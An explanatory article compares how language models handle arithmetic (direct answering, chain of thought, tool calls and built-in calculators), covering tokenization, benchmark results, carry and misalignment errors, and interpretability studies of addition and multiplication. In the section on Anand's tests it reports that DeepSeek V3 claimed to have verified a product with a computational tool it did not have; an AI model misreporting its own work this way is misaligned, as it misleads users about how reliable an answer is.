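# How language models do arithmetic: direct answers, chain of thought, tool calls and built-in calculators compared

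## What does reliable arithmetic mean, and which four methods are compared?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Chatbots and writing assistants run on these models, and people use them to total invoices as well as to draft letters. Arithmetic is an awkward task for a text predictor because a sum has exactly one right answer. The model can get that answer in four ways. It can write the answer directly, write out the working first, send the calculation to an outside program, or use an exact calculator built into the network. These methods differ in whether they stay correct on longer numbers, how much computation and text they need, and whether an observer can tell where the answer came from. The product 74,829 × 6,153 = 460,422,837 is enough to show how each method works.

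### How a model reads and writes a number

Before a model sees any text, software cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. For many models, the software splits numbers from the left into tokens of up to three digits. The number 74829 then becomes 748 and 29, 6153 becomes 615 and 3, and the answer becomes 460, 422 and 837. The value of a token therefore depends on how many digits come after it. In 74829 the token 748 stands for 74,800, but in 748291 it stands for 748,000.

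Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, listed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as using three-digit chunks, and PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama as giving each digit its own token. Qwen models also use single digits, while newer Llama models have tokens for all one-, two- and three-digit numbers, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). The choice affects accuracy. Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on adding seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt. Writing the numbers with commas, which forces a split every three digits from the right (74,829 becomes 74 and 829), raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found that the newer GPT-5 also added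 numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three.

In the network, each token becomes a list of numbers, its hidden state. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer revises the hidden states, drawing on those of earlier tokens. From the last token's final hidden state, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, normally yields one token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again. *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2024) describes this loop for text completion in general. The number of layers is the same whether the question is 2 × 3 or 74,829 × 6,153. The model writes from left to right, so it commits to the leading digits of an answer before it has written the rest.

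Training sets the network's parameters, which determine what each layer does. Pretraining is the long first stage, on general text. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task, such as multiplication problems with their answers, and it may change all the parameters or only a small added part. Fine-tuning does not always work. The University of Chicago paper *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* reports that models of 2 to 12 layers trained in the standard way got less than 1% accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers.

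### What counts as a right answer

A model does arithmetic reliably if it gives exactly the right answer for operands that were not in its training data. The usual score is exact match, which counts an answer only if every digit is right. For example, an answer of 460,422,937 scores zero if it differs from the true product by 100.

That strictness greatly affects how good a model looks. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so a score that rewarded closeness would have made it look nearly perfect. Researchers also have to decide which part of a reply counts as the answer. Bie and colleagues removed commas and looked for the run of digits nearest to the true sum. For a sum of 1234, they accepted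 "The answer is 1234." and even a reply that gave 1234 and then changed it to 9999, but they rejected 9991234000.

The definition also requires correct answers to problems the model did not meet in training. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers and 9,000 four-digit numbers, so there are 810 million products like 74,829 × 6,153. Nobody can test them all on a large model, so a published accuracy is an estimate from a sample. A model that answers twenty out of twenty problems correctly could still have a true error rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The remaining errors can also be hard to spot. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems, and the best of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, missed three. All three were sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, and the wrong answers were complete and looked just like right ones. Mohsenvand therefore distinguishes accuracy on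 a sample from a guarantee that covers every input. Length generalisation, which means staying correct on numbers with more digits than any in the training data, is harder still.

Calculating is also a different skill from understanding a question. Suppose a warehouse holds 74,829 boxes of 6,153 screws each and someone asks how many screws there are. The model must first recognize that it needs to multiply 74,829 by 6,153, and then work out the product. *GSM8K*, a widely used set of school word problems, gives each answer a single right-or-wrong label. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that this label mixes language understanding, planning and calculation, so it is hard to see which of them failed.

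Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested setting up a calculation separately from carrying it out. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. They asked models for the answer, 10, then in separate tests for the expression alone, 12 × (50/60), and for the value of the expression when it was given. Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models that wrote no working made fewer mistakes in setting up the expression than in calculating it. Even so, when letters replaced the numbers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a correct expression only 45.7% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model 76.8%.

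A model can also set up the wrong calculation, even when the arithmetic is then done correctly. Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, trained small models to turn word problems into programs, which a computer then ran. As the number of operations in a problem rose from two to four, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 44.0%, but the share of its programs that ran fell only from 98.3% to 96.3%. Most of the drop in accuracy came from programs that ran but did the wrong calculation. An exact calculator can't fix that kind of mistake, so evidence about arithmetic has to come mainly from tests that supply the operands and the operation.

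### The product by the school method

Long multiplication breaks 74,829 × 6,153 into one partial product for each digit of 6,153, shifted to its proper place.

| Digit of 6,153 | What it stands for | 74,829 times that |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 224,487 |
| 5 | 50 | 3,741,450 |
| 1 | 100 | 7,482,900 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 448,974,000 |
| | Sum | 460,422,837 |

Each line takes several small steps. For the top line, 9 × 3 is 27, so one writes 7 and carries 2 to the next column. Then 2 × 3 plus the carried 2 is 8, with nothing to carry. 8 × 3 is 24, so one writes 4 and carries 2, and so on to the left. Adding the four lines works the same way, starting from the units. The tens column holds 8, 5, 0 and 0, which add up to 13, so one writes 3 and carries 1.

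Carries move from right to left, but the model writes the answer from left to right. In the millions column, the digits 3, 7 and 8 add up to 18, and a carry of 2 from the column to the right makes 20. If that carry had been 1, the total would have been 19 and the answer would have begun 459 instead of 460. A model that answers directly, with three digits to a token, has to get this carry right before it writes anything. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) traces trouble with plain addition to the same mismatch. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit is 4 only because a carry from the units column passes through the tens column, where the digits add up to exactly 9.

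### Four ways to reach 460,422,837

In direct answering, the model reads the question and writes 460,422,837 without writing any intermediate steps, visible or hidden. This takes three forward passes if each token holds three digits, and nine if each holds one. If the model computes partial products or carries, it does so in its hidden states during those passes.

With chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before the answer. Here it might write the four partial products, add them one at a time (3,965,937, then 11,448,837, then 460,422,837) and state the result. Each step becomes part of the input to later forward passes. Reasoning models are trained to produce long chains of thought, often hidden from the user, before they reply.

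In a tool call, software outside the network does the calculation. The model writes a request containing 74829 * 6153, the software multiplies the numbers, and the result comes back as text for the model to use in its reply. In the prompts of *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025), for example, the model puts an expression between calculator tags, and the calculator's output follows between result tags.

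A built-in calculator does exact arithmetic inside the network. It takes the two operands and the multiplication sign from the hidden states, computes 460422837 and feeds the result back into the network, which writes the answer without showing any working. In *OccamLLM*, one such design, the hidden states control a separate component that performs exact arithmetic within a single step of text generation.

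Direct answering can be hard to tell from chain of thought in practice, because a model may write out working that nobody asked for. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured how often models wrote more than 16 tokens when a prompt asked for the answer alone. On *GSM8K* they did so 43% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off, wrote long answers to 76% of the questions. A judge examined 80 of these long answers and found a reasoning step in every one. An experiment that only asks for the answer may therefore be measuring chain of thought, unless the experimenters cap the length of the reply or check it.

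### The ten-feature table of January 2025

Dietz and Klakow (2025) compare all four methods in a table in *IGC*, which is short for Integrated Gated Calculator, the calculator they built into a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Their "basic LLM" corresponds to direct answering. They rate each method on ten features, grouped under five headings, with a tick, a cross or a circle. The caption does not define the circle, which presumably means "partly".

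| Feature | Question | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Tool call | Built-in calculator (IGC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | | | |
| Addition and subtraction | Does the model generalise on these tasks? | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Multiplication and division | Does the model generalise on these tasks? | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Efficiency** | | | | | |
| Single-step solutions | Does it run in constant time? | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
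| On GPU | Does it run entirely on the graphics chip that runs the network? | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| **Interpretability** | | | | | |
| Explicit representations | Can one tell when the model performs an operation? | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Modularity | Can one tell how the model uses the result? | ✗ | ○ | ○ | ✓ |
| **Integration** | | | | | |
| Internal | Does the calculation stay in the hidden states, with no tokens written for it? | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
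| Pretraining | Can developers train the method during pretraining? | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| **Extensibility** | | | | | |
| Dynamic number lengths | Can it work with operands of any size? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Generically extensible | Can developers extend it to other tasks? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ○ |

Dietz and Klakow scored their own method alongside the others, on features they picked themselves. Their method gets eight ticks, direct answering gets six, and chain of thought and tool calls get five each. However, they gave their method the only cross for number length, because its module has a maximum operand size that is fixed after training.

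The tally is still a poor guide to the methods. Chain of thought and tool calls each lose one mark under "single-step solutions" and another under "internal", both largely because they write extra tokens. The calculator gets a tick for pretraining, but Dietz and Klakow added it to an already pretrained model and only proposed training it during pretraining as future work. In the same passage, they say that developers could pretrain a tool-using model by the same technique, though this would use extra tokens. That is hard to reconcile with the cross for tool calls in the pretraining row.

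The "Dynamic number lengths" row must show whether a method accepts long operands, not whether it generalises to them, because direct answering has a tick there but crosses for all four operations. For example, a model can accept two 50-digit numbers and multiply them wrongly.

The most important mark is the cross for chain of thought on multiplication and division. Dietz and Klakow did not test chain of thought. They compared their module with published benchmark scores and a fine-tuned Llama model, and simply state that only external tools solve arbitrary arithmetic as reliably as their calculator. That judgement is out of date, at least for the strongest models. In Mohsenvand's comparison of October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right on every product of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Five models with downloadable weights did worse, answering between 149 and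 199 of the 220 problems. Most of their failures happened when they used up their 32,768-token allowance on long sums and products.

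## How accurate is a model that answers at once?

A model that writes only the answer is nearly always right on small numbers and gets worse as the operands grow. It starts making mistakes in multiplication and division at much shorter operand lengths than in addition. Newer models do better, but they are harder to test because many produce hidden reasoning even when the prompt asks for only the answer.

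In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, after seeing some solved examples, got every two-digit sum in its test right, but only about 80% of three-digit sums and under 10% of five-digit sums. It scored 29% on products of two two-digit numbers. Somani (2024) found that GPT-4o got only about 60% of arithmetic problems right without a calculator, even though OpenAI seemed to have trained it to write out long multiplication step by step.

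In May 2025, Anand informally tested 50 models on seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, in *Are LLMs any good at mental math*. GPT-3.5 Turbo got two right and GPT-4 Turbo got four. The hardest one GPT-4 Turbo solved was 12,345 × 6,789, a five-digit by four-digit multiplication, like 74,829 × 6,153. Of the 50 models, 96% solved 12 × 12, 58% solved 12,345 × 6,789, and 10% solved 1,234,567 × 8,901,234.

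### A hundred sums at every length

The most thorough test of addition is the February 2026 Google study by Bie and colleagues. They gave each model 10,000 sums, made from 100 pairs of random numbers of each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model with downloadable weights. They also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to execute code, which did much better. They used the lenient grading described earlier.

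Accuracy fell well below 100% for all six models without code execution as the numbers got longer. At 20 digits, most of them got a noticeable share of answers wrong. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, but beyond about 50 digits an ordinary calculator was far more accurate than any of them. The decline was uneven, though, and a model sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

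### Which models reasoned before answering

A reasoning model told to write only the answer can still work through the problem privately first. Bie and colleagues call the models they tested frontier reasoning models but do not state the reasoning settings, so the best guide to whether the models reasoned before answering is each one's default settings.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the model that developers get under the name GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and the version without reasoning has a different name. GPT-5 reasons with medium effort by default, and its lowest setting is "minimal". Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons, with a private budget of at least 128 tokens, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons by default, but developers can set its budget to zero. Claude Opus 4.1 reasoned only when developers turned reasoning on in each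 request, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 have no private reasoning mode.

If Bie and colleagues used the default settings, GPT-5 and both Gemini models probably reasoned before many of their answers, while Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 answered directly. In that case, only the results for the last three are good evidence about direct answering. The other results show that some private reasoning is not enough to make long addition reliable.

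Newer tests have the same problem. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a study of counting objects in pictures, asked for the answer alone and set reasoning effort to low. Gemini 3.7 Flash still spent a median of 480 hidden tokens on each answer, and Grok 4.20 spent 1,894. Some companies no longer let users turn reasoning off. Anthropic rejects requests to do so in Claude Opus 5.5, and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* lists the same restriction for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, although users can still turn reasoning off in Opus 4.7 and 4.8. When a model's reasoning can't be turned off, nobody outside the company can run a clean test of direct answering through the normal interface.

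### Shifted operands and missed carries

Most of the wrong sums fit one of two patterns. In the first, called misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had slid a few places left or right. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but sliding the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a misalignment if its first six digits matched the sum for some shift of up to ten places. A random wrong answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time.

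The other pattern is a close carry error. A column that totals 9 sends no carry to the left and a column that totals 10 does, so a slip of one in the total changes the next digit. Adding the two numbers of the running example involves both cases:

| | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74,829 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 6,153 | | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Carry from the right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
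| Column total | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Digit written | 8 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 2 |

The right answer is 80,982. A model that wrongly carries from the hundreds column will write 81,982, and one that omits the carry from the thousands column will write 70,982. Bie and colleagues counted a mistake as a close carry error if the leftmost wrong digit was one too high and the column to its right totalled 9, or one too low and that column totalled 10.

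Close carry errors and misaligned numbers together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. A close carry error usually makes only a few digits wrong, while misalignment can make nearly all of them wrong. Some models also gave answers at least 50% longer than the correct sum, sometimes thousands of digits long.

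### Why GPT-5 does better at multiples of three

GPT-5 is more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three, and the difference is clearest for long numbers. This seems to be because it splits numbers into three-digit tokens. A 21-digit number fills seven tokens exactly, but a 20-digit number ends in a two-digit token, which changes the place value of every token before it.

Bie and colleagues found the same three-digit rhythm in the misalignments of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appears to split numbers in the same way. They found no such rhythm in the models that read one digit per token. The size of the shift fits this explanation too:

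| Model | Private reasoning by default | Digits per token | Mistakes that fit the two patterns | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | Up to 3 | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | No | Up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Up to 3 | 62.9% | Either direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 1 | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 1 | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 1 | 55.6% | 1 place |

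When a model that reads three digits per token misaligns numbers, it tends to be off by a whole token. Models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often, though, so long tokens are not worse overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that long tokens may help if they are all the same length, but they compared different lengths and models and did not change how any one model split its numbers. Singh and Strouse used commas to change the splitting, and their large gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 support the same explanation.

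### A formula for carry errors

Close carry errors follow a simple rule fairly well. Suppose a sum has n close carries and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, whatever happened at the others. The answer is right only if all n go well, so

accuracy = (1 − p)ⁿ

For random operands, n depends on the length. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, ten add up to 9, nine to 8 and nine to 10. About half of all columns also receive a carry from the right. A column therefore totals 9 with a probability of ½ × 10% + ½ × 9% = 9.5%, and 10 with the same probability. This makes 19% of columns close carries, and Bie and colleagues give the figure as roughly 20%.

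A 100-digit sum then has about 19 close carries. If the model gets 1% of them wrong, its accuracy is 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%. If it gets 5% wrong, its accuracy drops to about 38%. To reach 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums, it could get only about one close carry in 1,900 wrong. A 1% error rate would give 96% accuracy on 20-digit sums but only 15% on 1,000-digit sums, so a model can look dependable in everyday use and still fail on long numbers.

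To test the rule, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They left out sums where a model had made some other kind of mistake, and chose the p that matched each model's error rate on the rest. The rule then predicts that a model will get exactly i close carries right before its first mistake with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. Gemma 3 27B matched this prediction closely, and the other models matched it less exactly. Several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than the rule predicts.

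The formula covers only carry errors, so it overestimates the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors come mostly from misaligning numbers. It also describes results across many sums and does not mean that each answer is random. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* cites earlier evidence that small changes to the operands can turn a right answer into a wrong one even when the software picks tokens without randomness.

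### Multiplication and division without reasoning

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight models from 2025 on sums, products and quotients with reasoning turned up and turned down. They used 500 problems for each operation. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and included decimals and negative numbers. The prompt told the models to give only the answer and not to use any tool, and an answer had to match to 15 significant digits. These are the results with reasoning switched off, or at its lowest setting for the two models that did not allow that:

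| Model | Reasoning | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Average tokens written per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | None | 50.0% | 15.6% | 13.6% | 11 |
| Qwen3 235B | None | 64.4% | 18.2% | 15.6% | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | None | 70.2% | 23.2% | 21.0% | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 72.2% | 13.6% | 17.4% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | None | 74.6% | 20.2% | 16.4% | 12 |
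| GPT-5 | Minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 101 |

Every model got less than a quarter of the products right. The last column shows which results measure direct answering. GPT-5 at its minimal setting used about 20 tokens, which leaves room for little more than a long answer, so it was in effect answering at once. Kimi K2 wrote 13 tokens on average for a sum but 78 for a product, so it probably wrote out some working for at least some products. With its reasoning set to high, GPT-5 got 97.8% of the same products right, so the low scores do not mean the problems were too hard for it.

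The wrong answers usually began with several correct digits. Kreitner and colleagues also measured how many leading digits were right before the first mistake, and for products the average was between 5 and 7 of the 15 digits, depending on the model. The scores for addition are lower than one might expect for numbers of this size, perhaps because two decimals of different lengths are easy to misalign.

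Shorter products are easier, and newer models have improved a great deal on them. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested models with reasoning turned off on products of two four-digit numbers, with ten solved examples in the prompt. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 71.8% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. Qwen3 235B got 69.6%, against 18.2% on the longer and more varied products above. GPT-5.5 is now an exception to the claim in UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication.

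### Three perfect scores in June 2026

Anand's *LLM Mental Math* (2025) extends the test of seven products to 67 models, with five attempts at each product. In the June 15, 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 attempts right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two other models got 30 each. Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10.

These scores do not show that the models can multiply such numbers at once. Anand does not state whether reasoning was on, and the prompt did not forbid written working, which appears often in replies from the 2025 round. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766, then treated 98,766 as 100,000 − 234 and got the wrong product. DeepSeek V3 wrote that it had checked its result with a reliable computational tool, although it had none.

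The 35 right answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only seven products. The operands are runs of consecutive digits, such as 123,456 and 987,654,321, and some of these products may appear on the web with their answers. The comparison with May 2025, when no model got credit for the nine-digit product, is also flawed because JavaScript had rounded the expected answer. The test may therefore have marked the correct answer, 121,932,631,112,635,269, as wrong. Anand fixed the error for the update but did not rerun the older models.

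### What prompts, examples and training change

Bie and colleagues tried several other wordings of the prompt, and none gave significantly better accuracy. Asking the model to show its working can help a lot, but then it is no longer answering at once.

Solved examples show the model what form the answer should take but do not make it calculate reliably. GPT-5.2 was given ten in the test above and still got two-thirds of the products wrong.

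Changing how the numbers are written helps more, as the gains from commas suggest. Loeber's survey, *Everything we know about LLMs doing Arithmetic*, puts the gain from reversing the digits at about 11%. When a model writes the units first, it can compute each carry before the digit that depends on it, as a person does on paper.

Training on problems and answers alone is unreliable too, as the University of Chicago researchers found with four-digit products. Kreitner and colleagues trained small models of 117 million parameters from scratch on 30 million examples of each task, ordered from easy to hard for the more difficult operations. With ordinary tokens of up to three digits, the models reached 92.6% accuracy on addition but only 29.0% on multiplication and 37.9% on division. With one digit per token, multiplication rose to 78.4% and division to 51.4%. Without the easy-to-hard ordering,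 the models with single-digit tokens got, on average, the first 48% of a product's digits right before making a mistake, compared with 89% with it.

Researchers got better results by changing how a model represents numbers. Loeber describes one experiment in which researchers reversed the digits, padded the numbers with zeros to a fixed length and added noise to the signals that mark each token's position. Their model got 100% of 12-digit products and 99% of 15-digit products right. Kreitner and colleagues stored each number as a single token made of its binary digits, and their small models then reached 97.8% accuracy on multiplication problems of the same kind as those in training.

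## What does the network compute internally, and why is multiplication harder than addition?

A model that answers without writing out steps has to do any carrying in its hidden states, where a user can't see it. Researchers have studied the internals of several such models and found that they add short numbers in ways quite unlike the school method. Their work also helps explain why models start making mistakes at far fewer digits in multiplication than in addition. A middle digit of a product depends on most of the digits in both operands, and ordinary training often fails to produce a network that combines them all.

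Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and neurons, which respond to patterns in a hidden state by adding to it. To find out what a part does, researchers often use patching. They run the model on two problems, copy some internal values from the first run into the second, and check whether the second answer changes to match the first.

### Adding by turning a dial

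*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each number fits in one token. Llama got 98.0% of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark first looked at how GPT-J's hidden state changes as the number goes up. One part grows steadily with the number, and other parts repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They therefore describe a number as a point on a kind of helix, with a straight axis for its size and circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and the circle with period 10 represents the units digit.

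With numbers stored like this, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. In the running example, the last two digits of the operands are 29 and 53. On the 10-step circle each step is 36°, so 29 sits at 324° and 53 at 108°. Their sum is 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the position of 2. On the 100-step circle the angles are 104.4° and 190.8°, which add to 295.2°, the position of 82.

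To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the hidden state of an operand with a copy built only from the helix formula. At the best layer, the copy raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state and 3.09 for a copy built from a formula without circles. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two operands' helices to the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the step in which the neurons combine the angles. The helix explained less for multiplying a number by 1.5, where the copy raised the score by 5.16 points, compared with 7.86 for the real hidden state.

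Llama 3.1 8B also seems to use this kind of addition for hours, days and months. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), it adds in base ten and then converts the result, so six months after August would be 8 + 6 = 14, which converts to 2, for February. But circles in the hidden states are not enough to show how a model calculates. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models with similar number representations can differ fundamentally in their underlying structure. It also found that in models trained on addition from scratch, how the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether the circles appear.

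### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, instead studied single neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They covered all four operations, again with numbers that fit in one token. Their main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds strongly to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first operand. No single neuron finds the answer, but the neurons' effects add up. For example, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 and another for results ending in 8 would together favor 158, 168 and 178.

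Nikankin and colleagues found that, for each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. They matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. The model still solved many of these problems because other rules also contributed to the right answer.

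They also found that, on average, more of these neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

The two accounts overlap. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the most important neurons in GPT-J respond in patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, and a rule such as "the first operand is even" is one such pattern. The accounts differ mostly on whether the result is an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it is, while Nikankin and colleagues place it somewhere between a robust algorithm and memorised answers. Either way it is approximate, since GPT-J missed almost a fifth of the sums of numbers below 100.

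### Carries in long sums

Neither study explains how a model carries from one token to the next, because all their numbers fit in one token. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and examined the hidden state behind each digit of the answer. The carry appeared there as a continuous quantity rather than a clean 0, 1 or 2. This quantity, which they call the carry potential, is the total of everything to the right of a column, measured in units of that column.

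In 74,829 + 6,153, the digits to the right of the thousands column are 829 and 153, which add up to 982. Dividing by 1,000 gives a carry potential of 0.982, and the true carry is its whole-number part, 0. Wen and colleagues propose that the model represents the carry potential with some random error and then rounds down. An upward error of 0.02 would change the carry to 1, which is the close carry error that Bie and colleagues counted in much larger models.

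If the proposal is right, mistakes should cluster where the carry potential is near a whole number and be rare elsewhere. Wen and colleagues found that pattern. They also trained small classifiers on the hidden states, which could often recover the right digit even when the model wrote a wrong one. So at least some of the mistakes happen late, after the network has computed most of what it needs.

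### What one digit of a product depends on

In a sum of two numbers, the carry into a column is 0 or 1, and the two digits in the column to its right determine which, unless they add up to 9.

A product has more to collect. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the calculation with columns numbered from 0 at the units. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two operands, then for column k:

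running sum = (all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The digit of the answer is the last digit of the running sum, and the carry is whatever stands before it. For 74,829 × 6,153 this gives:

| Column | Digit pairs | Total of pairs | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9×3 | 27 | 0 | 27 | 7 |
| Tens | 2×3, 9×5 | 51 | 2 | 53 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 8×3, 2×5, 9×1 | 43 | 5 | 48 | 8 |
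| Thousands | 4×3, 8×5, 2×1, 9×6 | 108 | 4 | 112 | 2 |
| Ten-thousands | 7×3, 4×5, 8×1, 2×6 | 61 | 11 | 72 | 2 |
| Hundred-thousands | 7×5, 4×1, 8×6 | 87 | 7 | 94 | 4 |
| Millions | 7×1, 4×6 | 31 | 9 | 40 | 0 |
| Ten-millions | 7×6 | 42 | 4 | 46 | 6 |

The last carry, 4, becomes the leading digit. The carries are larger than in the school layout because this method adds up all the digit products in a column before carrying.

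The ten-thousands digit depends on the four digit pairs in its own column, 7×3, 4×5, 8×1 and 2×6, and on the carry of 11 from the ten pairs in the columns to the right. So 14 of the 20 digit pairs affect this digit, and a small change in a distant column can alter it. For instance, lowering the units digit of the first operand by one gives 74,828 × 6,153 = 460,416,684 and changes the ten-thousands digit from 2 to 1.

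Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, showed how much this overlap matters. They trained a single-layer network to multiply five-digit numbers without written steps. When the second operand was a single digit padded with zeros, the network got 85.3% of the products right. With two adjacent digits, it got 5.2%. With two digits at opposite ends, as in 30,005, the partial products overlap less, and it got 16.8%. With five digits, it got no product entirely right. It still got the units digit right every time and the leading digit 91.3% of the time, but it got most of the digits in between right only about 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

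### Shortcuts for the digits at the ends

Larger models show the same pattern. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to multiply pairs of three- to five-digit numbers. Accuracy was above 95% for the first and last digits of the product and fell to about 10% in the middle. They attribute this to shortcuts that map a few input digits to one output digit.

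Deng, Li and colleagues measure how good a shortcut is by keeping a few of the input digits, setting the rest to zero, multiplying, and counting how often a particular digit of the answer comes out right. In the running example, keeping only the 9 and the 3 gives 27, which has the right units digit. The last digits of the two inputs give the right units digit for any product. Keeping only the 7 and the 6 gives 70,000 × 6,000 = 420,000,000, which has the right leading digit. No two digits reliably predict the ten-thousands digit. The models' accuracy at each position followed the quality of the best shortcut that used few digits. They conclude that models learn the easiest shortcuts first and do not learn multiplication as a procedure.

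The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The end columns also need the fewest digit pairs in the real procedure, so a network learning that procedure would probably master them first. The small networks trained in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last, and they still developed an explicit representation of the carry.

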